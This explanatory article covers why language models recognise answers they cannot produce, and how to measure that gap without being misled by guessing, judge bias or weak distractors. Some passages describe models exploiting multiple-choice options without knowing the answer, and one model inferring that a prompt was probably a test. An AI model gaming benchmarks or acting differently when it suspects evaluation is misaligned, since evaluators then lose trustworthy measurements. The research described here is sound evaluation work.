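# Why a language model can recognise a correct answer in conversation but fail to produce it alone

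## What is the difference between recognising an answer and producing it?

Large language models can often recognise a correct answer that they fail to produce when asked the question. Producing an answer means answering an open question correctly without being given any candidate answers. Recognising one means accepting a correct candidate and rejecting plausible wrong ones. The recognition-production gap is the difference between how well a model does these two tasks on the same questions. Many papers call it the generation-verification gap or the generator-validator gap.

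In an invented conversation, a user asks an assistant which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and the assistant answers that it was the Stone Roses. The user replies, "Wasn't it Oasis?" The assistant agrees, apologises, and correctly explains that Oasis came from Manchester, that the Boardwalk was a club in the same city, and that the band made its debut there before it had a record contract. The question comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which uses it as an example of an error whose cause is hard to tell from the outside.

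The second reply looks like recognition, but one accepted answer isn't enough to establish that. The assistant might have agreed just as readily if the user had suggested the Smiths, which would be a distractor (a plausible wrong answer). Agreeing to it because the user seemed to believe it would be deference.

### How a model writes an answer

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), illustrates this with the string "So long and thanks for". The next token has a probability of 0.44 of being "all" and 0.33 of being "the", with lower probabilities for "your" and "that". The system picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Once "all" has been added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77.

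A model can pick the next token in more than one way. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) describes greedy decoding as the simplest strategy. It takes the most probable token at every step, so it would write "all" every time. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so "all" would come out about 44 times in 100. Repeated sampling means asking the same question several times in this way and collecting the answers. The choice of method affects whether a model appears not to know an answer. Suppose the wrong band's name starts with a token at 0.45 and the right band's with one at 0.40. Greedy decoding will start the wrong name every time, while sampling will start the right one about two times in five.

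Many current models also write intermediate text, known as thinking, before the final answer. Each token of this text becomes input for the tokens that follow, so a model that writes "possibly Oasis" while thinking can then check that candidate. Producing an answer with thinking may therefore involve a good deal of recognition.

The model uses the same loop in a conversation. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the developer sends the full history with each request, though a newer feature can store it for a short time instead. OpenAI also describes requests to its models as stateless. To write its second reply about the Boardwalk, the model therefore processes the original question, its own wrong answer and the user's suggestion as one text, along with any instructions the developer put at the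 start. Anthropic notes that earlier assistant turns need not come from the model, so a researcher can write the wrong first answer by hand and see what the model does next.

### Why "What is X?" and "Is X equal to Y?" are different computations

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, a study of how training shapes the gap, contrast two questions about one fact: "What is the capital of France?" and "Is Paris the capital of France?" Under greedy decoding, a model answers the open question correctly only if the right token beats every other token in its vocabulary, and it has to repeat the feat for each further token of the answer. For a question q and an answer y made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of writing the whole answer is

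P(y | q) = P(y₁ | q) × P(y₂ | q, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | q, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If an answer has five tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.8, the probability of producing the whole answer is only about 0.33. In practice, the first token often accounts for most of the difficulty. An earlier draft of the same textbook, from January 2026, gives the example of asking who wrote *The Origin of Species*, where "Darwin" is the likely next token once the model has written "Charles".

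For the yes/no question, the comparison is between P(Yes | q, y) and P(No | q, y). The candidate y is now to the right of the bar because the user supplies it, whereas before it was on the left and the model had to produce it. The result can now draw on associations the model learned for Paris as well as those it learned for France. Guessing also succeeds more often, since random yes/no answers are right half the time if half the candidates are correct.

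Nothing in this process forces the two results to agree. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training models to be more consistent, gives two examples from the small model Gemma-2-2B. The model favours "Yes" when asked whether poodles are mammals, but "mammal" is a comparatively unlikely continuation of "A poodle is a kind of". This may be weaker evidence of inconsistency than it seems, because "dog" is also a good answer and takes probability away from "mammal". The second example is clearer and shows that the gap can also run the other way. "Fruit" is the model's most likely continuation when it completes a sentence about what kind of thing olives are, but it answers "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

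There is also evidence from inside the models, which pass their input through a stack of layers. Researchers can trace which parts of which layers drive a given output. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) did this for four small models on word problems that add two single-digit numbers. The models computed the sum mainly in the higher layers. The parts that judged whether a written solution was valid were in the middle layers, before the result had fully formed, and relied heavily on whether the numbers in the solution matched one another. In this case, the models were worse at checking solutions than at producing them, and their checking improved markedly when the researchers fed activity from higher layers back into lower ones.

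A model's verdict can change with the format in which it must answer. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma-3-12B two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. The model rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked simply whether they were similar. Across five models, the researchers traced such conflicts to a shared evaluating part that feeds separate parts for each answer format. In four of the five, disabling the shared part hurt performance on knowledge tests no more than disabling an equally large random set of parts, and often much less. The main knowledge tests were themselves multiple-choice or yes/no, so the experiment separates judging quality from retrieving facts, rather than recognising an answer from producing it.

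Training can also affect open answers and multiple-choice answers differently. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on a specialist domain, the share of exactly correct answers on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, fell from 65.03% to 43.95%. Scores on the multiple-choice tests MMLU and MedMCQA held steady or rose slightly. These tests ask about different facts, so the contrast suggests a gap between recognising and producing answers but does not measure it.

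### Recall and recognition in human memory

Psychologists made a similar distinction long before language models existed. In 1885, Hermann Ebbinghaus published experiments in which he memorised lists of nonsense syllables and tested himself after varying delays. Later memory research distinguished tests by how much help the participant gets. In free recall, the participant studies a list and then names the items in any order. In cued recall, the experimenter gives a prompt, such as one word of a studied pair, and the participant supplies the other. In a recognition test, the experimenter shows an item and the participant decides whether it was on the list.

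People are usually better at recognising an answer than recalling it. One long-standing theory holds that to recall something, people search memory for possibilities and then decide among them, whereas recognition needs only the decision. But Endel Tulving and his colleagues found that a good cue can help more than seeing the answer itself. Their participants sometimes failed to recognise a word they had studied, then recalled it when they saw the word it had been paired with.

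Asking a model an open question is more like cued recall than free recall, because words in the question, such as "Boardwalk" and "first gig", are already cues. A hint adds another cue, and a proposed answer turns the task into recognition.

The analogy with human memory is useful for describing tasks but much weaker as an account of what happens inside a model. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) uses "recall" and "recognition" as names for task demands rather than distinct mental processes, which is a sensible rule for models as well. The paper reports several classic memory experiments run on language models. The models falsely "remembered" words that were merely related to those on a list, as people do. However, they showed no advantage for items at the beginning and end of a list at the lengths tested, and meaningless material reduced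 their performance less than it does people's. The lists in these experiments were part of the prompt, whereas a model that fails to name Oasis has no list in its prompt and depends on what it retained in its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

Calderon and colleagues compare facts that a model has stored but fails to recall to the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person is sure they know a name but cannot produce it. They also mention the feeling of knowing, in which people predict that they would recognise an answer they cannot recall. They say they are not claiming that models work as human minds do. The Boardwalk conversation shows one difference, which is that a person with a name on the tip of the tongue notices that it is missing, while the assistant named the wrong band without any sign of difficulty.

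### Factual, computational and aesthetic gaps

Results about one sort of question do not automatically carry over to another. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three classes of gap.

A factual gap is a failure to produce stored information that the model can recognise. For example, a model may confirm that Paris is the capital of France but answer "London" when asked to name the capital. Researchers can score such answers objectively and, in principle, trace them to particular training data. Davidson and colleagues make use of this by teaching models invented facts and tracking when the models can recognise them and when they can produce them.

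A computational gap arises where finding a solution takes more work than checking one. A person looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 might try 23 primes by hand before reaching 89. Given 89 and 97, the same person needs only one multiplication to check them. Answers can again be scored objectively, but a model's ability to carry out a procedure seems to draw on many scattered training examples, so it is much harder to trace that ability back to its sources.

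An aesthetic gap is a gap between recognising quality and producing it. Many readers can tell that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant but could not write a page of it. Davidson and colleagues point out that models, similarly, can prefer a stronger model's output to their own without being able to match it. It is hard to show that such a preference is right because there is no answer key.

Real questions combine factual recall and computation. A physics problem, for example, may require a model to recall a formula and then carry out a derivation, and the model can fail at either step.

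### Three meanings of "cannot produce"

Saying that a model "cannot produce" an answer may mean that it failed once, failed in many samples, or fails under every phrasing of the question.

A single failure is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test in which models turn programming problems into formal specifications, includes three runs of gpt5.3-codex on the same 581 problems. The model solved between 56% and 58% of them in each run. It solved 439 problems at least once, but only 202 all three times. It solved the other 237 in only one or two runs, so anyone judging from a single run could have concluded either that the model could solve them or that it couldn't.

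Repeated sampling supports a stronger claim. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, which *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) uses to look for correct answers that are not a model's most likely output. If c of n collected answers are correct, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

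where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the collection are all wrong. With one correct answer among eight, pass@1 is 12.5% and pass@4 is already 50%.

*Blind Spots* (2026) gave models 32 attempts at each of a set of tasks done by typing commands into a computer. The small model Tmax-9B solved about 55% of the tasks on a single attempt, compared with 72.8% for the larger GLM-5.2, but it solved 84% at least once in 32 attempts. The small model could therefore do many of the tasks it failed on a single attempt, but not reliably.

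Even so, repeated failures show only that a model's chance of success is probably low, not that it is zero. A model that is right one time in ten has a 43% chance of getting eight attempts in a row wrong. A correct answer among many samples can also be luck, because a model that guesses will eventually be right if the question has few possible answers.

The strongest claim, that a model fails under every phrasing, is also the hardest to establish, because someone may always find a prompt that works. Calderon and colleagues tested it in part. They asked four questions about each of 2,150 facts, with two wordings in each direction (for example, from Oasis to the Boardwalk and from the Boardwalk to Oasis), and sampled eight answers per question. They counted a fact as known only if more than half of the gradable answers to each of the four questions were correct. By that standard, leading models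 such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro failed to recall 26–34% of the facts directly, and 11–12% even with thinking.

Those percentages count a fact as a failure even if a model answers three of the four questions perfectly and fails the fourth, so they do not mean that the models failed under every phrasing. For most models, the direction of the question mattered more than its wording. Across 104 statistical tests, the researchers found no significant difference between wording close to the source text and a natural rephrasing. The assistant in the Boardwalk conversation failed once, in one direction, and the same model might well name the club if someone asked where Oasis played its first gig.

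## How can the gap be measured without being misled?

The gap is the difference between a model's recognition and production scores, so an error in either score can create a false gap or hide a real one. Recognition scores are especially easy to inflate, because a model can accept or pick the right answer without recognising it as correct.

### Test formats and what guessing earns

The open question about the Boardwalk club can be turned into a recognition test in several ways, and a model that guesses would score differently on each.

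| Format | What the model gets | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Open answer | The question alone | Close to zero, unless few answers are possible |
| Yes-or-no check | The question and one candidate: "Was it Oasis?" | 50%, if half the candidates are correct |
| Pairwise choice | The question and two candidates: Oasis or the Stone Roses | 50% |
| Multiple choice | The question and a longer list of candidates | 25% with four options, 10% with ten |

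Suppose a model answers 40% of open questions correctly and scores 55% when the same questions come with four options. That looks like a 15-point gap, but guessing accounts for all of it: a model that knew 40% of the answers and guessed the other 60% would pick up another 15 points by luck. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, subtract this expected score from the observed one. With A for accuracy and k options, the excess is

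E = A(multiple choice) − [A(open) + (1 − A(open)) / k]

The excess is labelled exploitation because it depends on seeing the options. But it could equally contain real recognition, and the formula can't separate the two.

Another common correction rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and answering everything correctly scores 1. If a is the raw accuracy and c is the accuracy expected from chance, the corrected score is (a − c) / (1 − c). *Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) uses it for four-option questions, where a raw 62.5% becomes 50%. The correction assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer guesses evenly among all the options. If the model can rule out one of the four, it guesses right a third of the time, and the correction is too small.

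Pairwise choice can mislead too, because the order of the candidates affects which one the model picks. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), which compares eight models as judges of other models' answers, reports that swapping the two answers changed 32% of the verdicts of the small Qwen3-1.7B and 14.7% of those of the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7. A careful tester shows both orders and gives credit only when the model picks the right answer both times, which lowers the chance score from 50% to 25% for a model that guesses independently each time.

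### Balanced recognition accuracy

Production accuracy is the share of open questions that a model answers correctly. Recognition needs two rates, because accepting correct candidates is worth little if the model accepts everything. Balanced recognition accuracy is their mean:

balanced recognition accuracy = (share of correct candidates accepted + share of distractors rejected) / 2

In an invented example, a model has answered 100 questions wrongly. A tester shows it the correct answer to each question and it accepts 80 of them, which someone might report as 80% recognition. In fresh conversations, the tester then shows it one plausible wrong answer per question, and it accepts 60 and rejects 40. Its balanced recognition accuracy is (80 + 40) / 2 = 60%, 10 points above guessing. A model would produce the same figures if it knew 20 of the answers and said yes to three quarters of the candidate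 answers for the other 80 questions.

The 20-point difference is Youden's J, a statistic long used in medical testing. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing judges and show that it carries the same information as balanced accuracy, since J = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. Unlike ordinary accuracy, neither measure changes with the mix of correct and wrong candidates. In one of their cases, only 8.3% of the examples belonged to the class the judges had to detect, and the worse of two judges had the higher ordinary accuracy, 90% against 85%.

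Acceptance bias is the tendency to call candidates correct whether or not they are, and it can be very large. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models checked feedback that models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Most of the checkers accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a checker with exactly those rates would have an ordinary accuracy of about 91% and a balanced accuracy of about 60%. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%.

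Some tasks produce the opposite bias, towards rejecting correct answers. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check the work of AI agents. Depending on the model, the programs accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of the valid solutions but rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the invalid ones. Writing a checking program is very different from answering "Wasn't it Oasis?", so this is poor evidence that newer models have lost their acceptance bias in conversation. But it does mean that a tester can't assume the direction of the bias and has to measure both how often a model accepts correct answers and how often it rejects wrong ones.

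### Testing the questions the model failed

Balanced accuracy can still mislead if it is calculated over all questions, including those the model can already answer. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 open questions correctly and has a balanced recognition accuracy of 75% over all 100. This looks like a gap of 25 points, but a model would get the same result if it recognised the answers to the 50 questions it could already answer and guessed on the rest. It would then be at chance on the 50 questions it failed, which are the ones that test whether a model can recognise answers it cannot produce.

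Averages can also hide cases where a model recognises an answer it failed to produce. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, tested the small model Qwen2.5-7B on hard problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH. It solved about 52% of them as open questions. When it had to judge each option separately, accepting the right one and rejecting all the others, it succeeded on about 50%. These averages show almost no gap, but the model often passed one test and failed the other on the same problem, with mismatches in both directions. Agreement between the two sets of results was 0.43 on Scott's π, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

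Rejection sampling misses part of the gap. In this method, the model writes several answers and keeps those it judges correct, and researchers measure how much the filtering helps. Filtering can't recover a correct answer that the model never writes, even if the model would have recognised it. Davidson and colleagues note that an earlier study used this method on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and found no gap for Qwen-2, whereas their own tests with invented facts found one at a certain stage of training.

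The tester also has to check that apparent failures are real. Each question needs several attempts, and how they are graded matters as much as how many there are. *Knowing but Not Saying* examines 300 trivia questions that a model had answered correctly before fine-tuning but, according to a strict comparison with the stored answer, wrongly afterwards. In 77.3% of the cases, the problem was the format or wordiness of the reply. Putting four worked examples in the prompt recovered 90% of the 300. If a test counted all 300 as production failures, much of the gap it measured would not be real.

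A lenient grader causes the reverse problem. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that a judge that calls every answer correct will report 100% accuracy, whatever the true figure. A less extreme judge can also distort the score. If a model's true production accuracy is 30% and the judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, the reported accuracy is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 40% = 56.5%, and many real failures are left out of the test because they were marked correct.

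The best remedy at present is to give the judge a reference answer and ask only whether the reply matches it. Chandak and colleagues found that a model with 1.7 billion parameters, used this way, agreed almost perfectly with rule-based grading on MATH (0.97 on Scott's π). DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached only 0.72 without a reference answer. Matching works less well when a question has many correct answers, as with proofs or translations.

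### How to pass a multiple-choice test without knowing the answer

Multiple choice is the easiest recognition test to run, but a model can sometimes pick the right answer from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where random guessing would score 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would score 10%. On the revised version of TruthfulQA, which has two options per question, it scored 83%. In the original TruthfulQA, a solver could often find the right option by looking for the odd one out. GPT-4 Turbo generated the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and the researchers suspect that model-written options are easier to distinguish from the correct answer.

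This shows how much the options reveal about the correct answer, but a model that also sees the question may not use that information. Still, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, without any fine-tuning.

A model can also find the right option by discarding those that seem impossible, or by putting each number back into an equation to see which one fits. Raman and colleagues looked for such effects in 27 models on 15 benchmarks. When models reasoned before seeing the options, their multiple-choice scores tracked their scores on open questions fairly well. Large models that could reason after seeing the options often did much better than on open questions. The researchers also replaced one option in every question with a statement that no other option was correct. With four options, this statement was the right answer a quarter of the time, and a model that picked the least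 bad of the other options would get those questions wrong. This change reduced the advantage of seeing the options.

A model that can always tell whether an answer is right can also solve any multiple-choice question, by checking each option in turn. But a model that always picks the right option may still be unable to check a single answer, because it relies on the guarantee that one of the options is right. A user who writes "Wasn't it Oasis?" offers no such guarantee, so a yes-or-no test is closer to ordinary conversation. The tester still has to word the question neutrally, to avoid encouraging the model to agree.

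The result depends on the distractors, whatever the format. Zhong and colleagues asked GPT-4o who wrote each of 9,108 academic papers, and it largely failed on 8,342 of them. They then showed it the correct author list alongside three distractors and varied how they made the distractors.

| Distractors | Correct choices on the failed papers | After chance correction |
|---|---|---|
| Random researchers from the same field | 93.9% | 92% |
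| True list with one name swapped for a researcher in the same field | 91.5% | 89% |
| True list with one name swapped for a real collaborator of the first author | 76.9% | 69% |

For papers with at most two citations, the corrected score over all papers, failed or not, fell from 79% with random researchers to 53% with collaborators. Some of the original success evidently came from knowing roughly who works with whom. Much of the recognition remains even in the hardest version, but two features of the test may make the model look better than it is. First, "largely failed" includes replies that named some of the authors, as long as more than half of the names in the true and proposed lists combined were wrong or missing. Second, if the swapped position varied from one distractor to the next, the correct list would usually be the only one whose names all recurred in other options, so a model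 could find it without knowing the paper. Repeating the test with the titles hidden would show whether this affects the scores.

The hardest distractor is often the model's own wrong answer. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that a checker can be very good at catching random errors and still accept the errors its own model tends to make, so a test has to include those. For the assistant in the Boardwalk conversation, the Stone Roses would be a much more informative distractor than ABBA.

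Each question also needs a balance of correct and incorrect candidates. If most of the correct candidates come from easy questions and most of the incorrect ones from hard questions, a model can score well by accepting any answer to a question that looks easy. *Variation in Verification* (2025) addresses this by drawing eight responses to each problem, half correct and half incorrect where enough of each exist.

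### When the judge has answered the question too

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most thorough comparisons of answering and judging. Eleven models served as judges on 21 tasks, including school mathematics, academic exam questions and comparisons of chatbot replies. Each judge first answered the questions itself. It then labelled answers from three generally weaker models as correct or incorrect, without seeing a reference answer.

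A model can seem better at judging answers to questions it got right just because those questions are easy. Other models tend to get easy questions right too, so a judge that accepts most answers will score well on them. This may explain part of the difference on MMLU-Pro, for example, where Llama 3.1 405B had a judging score of 88.75 on questions it had answered correctly and 32.74 on those it had got wrong. The score was F1, which combines the share of correct answers the judge accepts with the share of its acceptances that are right.

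The researchers therefore sorted the cases into four groups, according to whether the judge had solved the question itself and whether the answer it was assessing was correct. Judges were generally best at assessing correct answers, whether or not they had solved the question themselves. They were much worse at spotting wrong answers, even to questions they had solved. The share of answers they called correct exceeded the share that were actually correct by 11 to 22 points on MMLU-Pro and by 23 to 36 points on a set of writing comparisons.

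For the recognition-production gap, the relevant cells are the two in which the judge had failed the question. High acceptance of correct answers in these cells is weak evidence of recognition, because the same judge often accepts wrong answers too. On MMLU-Pro questions it had failed, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite accepted correct answers at a higher rate than the stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash did. Lin and colleagues attribute such results to the weaker model's greater tendency to say "correct".

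To remove this effect, they calculated a partial correlation. Let G record whether the judge answered the question correctly, J whether its verdict was right, and A whether the answer it assessed was correct. With r for an ordinary correlation, the link between G and J that remains once A is held fixed is

r(G, J | A) = [r(G, J) − r(G, A) × r(J, A)] / √[(1 − r(G, A)²) × (1 − r(J, A)²)]

In the main results, 25 of the 33 combinations of judge and dataset had a value below 0.3, and none exceeded 0.5. On MMLU-Pro, which had the most questions, all eleven judges fell between 0.13 and 0.29. A model's success on a question is therefore a rather weak predictor of whether it will judge someone else's answer to that question correctly.

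This is weaker evidence about production than it may appear. On MMLU-Pro the judges saw the options when they "generated" their answers, and on the chatbot tasks they chose the better of two replies. Only the school mathematics tasks asked for open answers, and there the judges made so few mistakes that the cells for failed answers were nearly empty. Much of the study therefore compares choosing an answer with checking one. Its evidence of acceptance bias doesn't depend on whether the judges chose or produced their answers.

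More recent models show a similar split on harder, fully open-ended tasks. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) matches 31 proof-writing problems with 91 proofs to check. Across models, skill at writing proofs had a rank correlation of only 0.214 with overall checking skill, but 0.784 with the rate of rejecting invalid proofs. GPT-5.5 was good at writing proofs and at catching bad ones, but it also rejected many valid ones. The exact figures are uncertain because there are so few problems, but a single checking score would have hidden this pattern.

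Lin and colleagues also tried giving each judge its own earlier answer as a reference. The partial correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 now exceeded 0.5. On MMLU-Pro, when the judges' own answers were right, their scores for spotting wrong answers rose from 0.46–0.75 to 0.78–0.97. When their own answers were wrong, they judged worse, because they tended to mark down correct answers that differed from their own. Self-reference is useful for a judge that usually knows the answer, but it is a bad way to measure the gap. It makes recognition depend on production for exactly the questions where a tester wants to see whether a model can recognise an answer it failed to produce.

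### Why agreement with oneself is not correctness

Earlier work tested whether models agree with themselves. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) opens with the example of ChatGPT, which in September 2023 answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8 but said "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. The paper defines generator-validator consistency as the share of cases in which a model's verdict fits the answer it has just generated.

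A model that always outputs "correct" would score perfectly on a naive version of this measure. To prevent that, the researchers prompted models for wrong answers as well as right ones, or turned the check into a choice between two options in random order, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time, and the open model Alpaca-30B was consistent 60% of the time.

Consistency is easy to measure because it needs no answer key, but for the same reason it can't measure the gap. If the correct answer is Oasis, an assistant that names the Stone Roses and then confirms that answer is consistent but wrong both times. An assistant that names the Stone Roses and then rejects them in favour of Oasis is counted as inconsistent, although it has recognised the correct answer after failing to produce it. Training for consistency raised Alpaca-30B's consistency score from 60% to 93%,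 while the accuracy of its verdicts improved by only 6.3%.

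## Why can a model recognise a fact it cannot recall?

Language models seem to need less exposure to a fact to recognise it than to produce it. This is hard to show with real facts, because researchers rarely know how often a fact appeared in a model's training data. Davidson and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing facts and controlling how much the models were trained on them.

The researchers used other language models to generate 150 facts in six areas, including medicine and politics. One was that a medicine called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. Each fact came with ten sentences that stated it in different words. The researchers trained eight open models on these sentences, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families. The smaller models had three to four billion parameters and the larger ones 11 to 14 billion.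 The training text contained no questions.

After each pass through the sentences, the researchers asked the models to name the cure (production) and to judge whether Hoibalbali was the cure (recognition). They asked the recognition question in two forms, whether the answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, so a model that always replied "True" would score 50%. They also checked that the models hadn't started calling Hoibalbali a cure for real diseases such as malaria.

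### Recognition comes first and lasts longer

In all four model families, at both sizes, recognition developed before production. For a while, a model could confirm facts well above chance but produce almost none of them. Production usually caught up with more training, and faster in the larger models, but the smaller Phi-4 model still had a gap at the end. The gap was not visible in the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text. The loss could fall steadily while the gap opened, peaked and closed.

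The order makes sense, because a weak link between two names may be enough for a model to confirm an answer but not to write it out. But the recognition test was fairly easy. The wrong pairings joined an invented name to a real one, such as Hoibalbali and malaria, because there is no clear answer to whether one invented medicine cures another invented disease. A model could reject such a pairing just because it had never read the two names together. The experiment therefore shows that the models had learned which names belonged together, but not that they could have told Hoibalbali from another invented medicine they had read about.

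In the second phase, the researchers continued training the models on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences from a Wikipedia-based dataset. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed. Their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher score, especially in the larger models and in those trained longer on the invented facts. Later training can therefore make recall fall behind recognition again after it has caught up. Commercial models undergo a lot of further training after they first encounter a fact, so they may once have been able to produce some of the answers they now only recognise.

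### When a model accepts both the old answer and the new one

In the third phase, Davidson and colleagues rewrote every training sentence with a new answer, so that a different medicine cured Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained the models on the new sentences. The models then named the new medicine and almost never the old one. But when asked about each medicine separately, they accepted both. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state.

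The new sentences stated the new answer but not that the old one was wrong. When the model is asked to name a cure, it has to choose between the two medicines, and it gives the more recent one. When it is asked about each medicine in a separate yes-or-no question, it doesn't have to choose, so it can still confirm the old one. News often updates facts in the same way. An article about a company's new chief executive may not spell out that the previous one has left. A model may therefore confidently confirm an outdated answer that a user proposes, even though it would have given the current answer to an open question.

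The researchers looked for the same effect in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, which were flagship models when the study appeared in May 2026. They asked the models whether a song had held a given position on the Billboard Hot 100, the American singles chart, in a given week. The models were less likely to reject a song that had held the position in a nearby week than a random song from the top ten. The effect was strongest for songs one week away and had faded by five weeks. This result is only loosely comparable with the experiment on invented facts, because a song from a nearby week is the correct answer for that week, and the models may have confused the dates.

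### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Researchers can't control what commercial models are trained on, but they can choose facts that the web covers more or less thoroughly. Davidson and colleagues used daily closing values of the S&P 500 index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning numbers from the Mega Millions lottery, all from 2002 to 2024. For the recognition test, they showed the models each correct figure and, separately, an altered one. They changed index values by up to 2%, scores by up to ten points, and two of the five lottery numbers by up to 20.

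The results went through three stages as coverage increased. For old and obscure events, the models could neither produce nor recognise the figures. Then recognition improved, so the models could recognise figures they couldn't produce. Finally, production caught up with recognition. The share index reached this last stage earliest, and the lottery numbers didn't reach it for any year.

The averages across all three sets of facts require more careful interpretation. The last column of this table rescales balanced recognition accuracy so that guessing scores 0.

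| Model | Produced | Correct figures accepted | Altered figures rejected | Balanced recognition accuracy | After chance correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% | 46% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% | 26% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39% | −22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% | 34% |

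Developers make the smaller models in each family by distillation, which means training them to imitate a larger model. Davidson and colleagues conclude that distillation widens the gap between recognition and production, because the difference grows from 28 points in GPT 5.4 to 39 in GPT 5.4 nano, and from 18 to 31 in the Gemini models. But these are raw differences, which tend to grow as a model knows less and guesses more. GPT 5.4 nano had the largest difference even though its recognition was worse than guessing.

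After the chance correction, the average gap almost disappears in most of the models and slightly reverses in GPT 5.4 mini. On these figures, distillation seems to have weakened both abilities without widening the gap between them. But real gaps remain for some groups of facts. GPT 5.4 produced 50% of the scores for basketball games from around 2013, while its balanced recognition accuracy was 84%, or 68% after the correction.

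There is better evidence that distillation increases acceptance bias, at least for Gemini. Gemini 3.1 Pro was about as good at rejecting altered figures as at accepting correct ones, whereas Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite accepted 78% of correct figures and rejected only 56% of altered ones. GPT 5.4 had a bias of 18 points at full size and about the same in its smaller versions.

Some verdicts had little to do with memory. Several models declined open questions they were likely to get wrong, but none declined a yes-or-no question. In one reply about lottery numbers, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that statements in prompts like this often match the historical record. In another, it concluded that the numbers were probably made up as a test.

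### Facts that models have stored but fail to recall

A model can give a wrong answer because it never stored the fact or because it stored the fact but failed to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon et al.) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to tell these two cases apart.

They count a fact as encoded if a model can reproduce it in a setting similar to the text it probably learned from. The model gets the opening of the Wikipedia article up to the point where the answer appears. The Oasis text, for example, stops just before the name of the club where the band played its first gig. With thinking switched off, the model either completes the sentence or answers a direct question added to the text. It passes if more than half of its gradable answers to either task are correct. To count as knowing the fact, it has to pass all four ordinary questions, which come without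 the article.

Combining the two tests, with and without thinking, gives five profiles. The table shows the share of facts in each for two leading models and for the much smaller Gemma 3 27B.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Pro | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | 4.0% | 1.6% | 23.1% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with thinking | 12.2% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
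| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | 61.6% | 72.2% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 21.5% | 14.9% | 8.6% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

GPT-5 had encoded 95% of the facts and Gemini-3-Pro 98%. The 26–34% that they failed to recall directly were all facts they had encoded. (The paper's introduction gives 25–33%.) Size helped storage more than recall. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that future gains in accuracy may come more from better use of what models already store than from larger models or more data.

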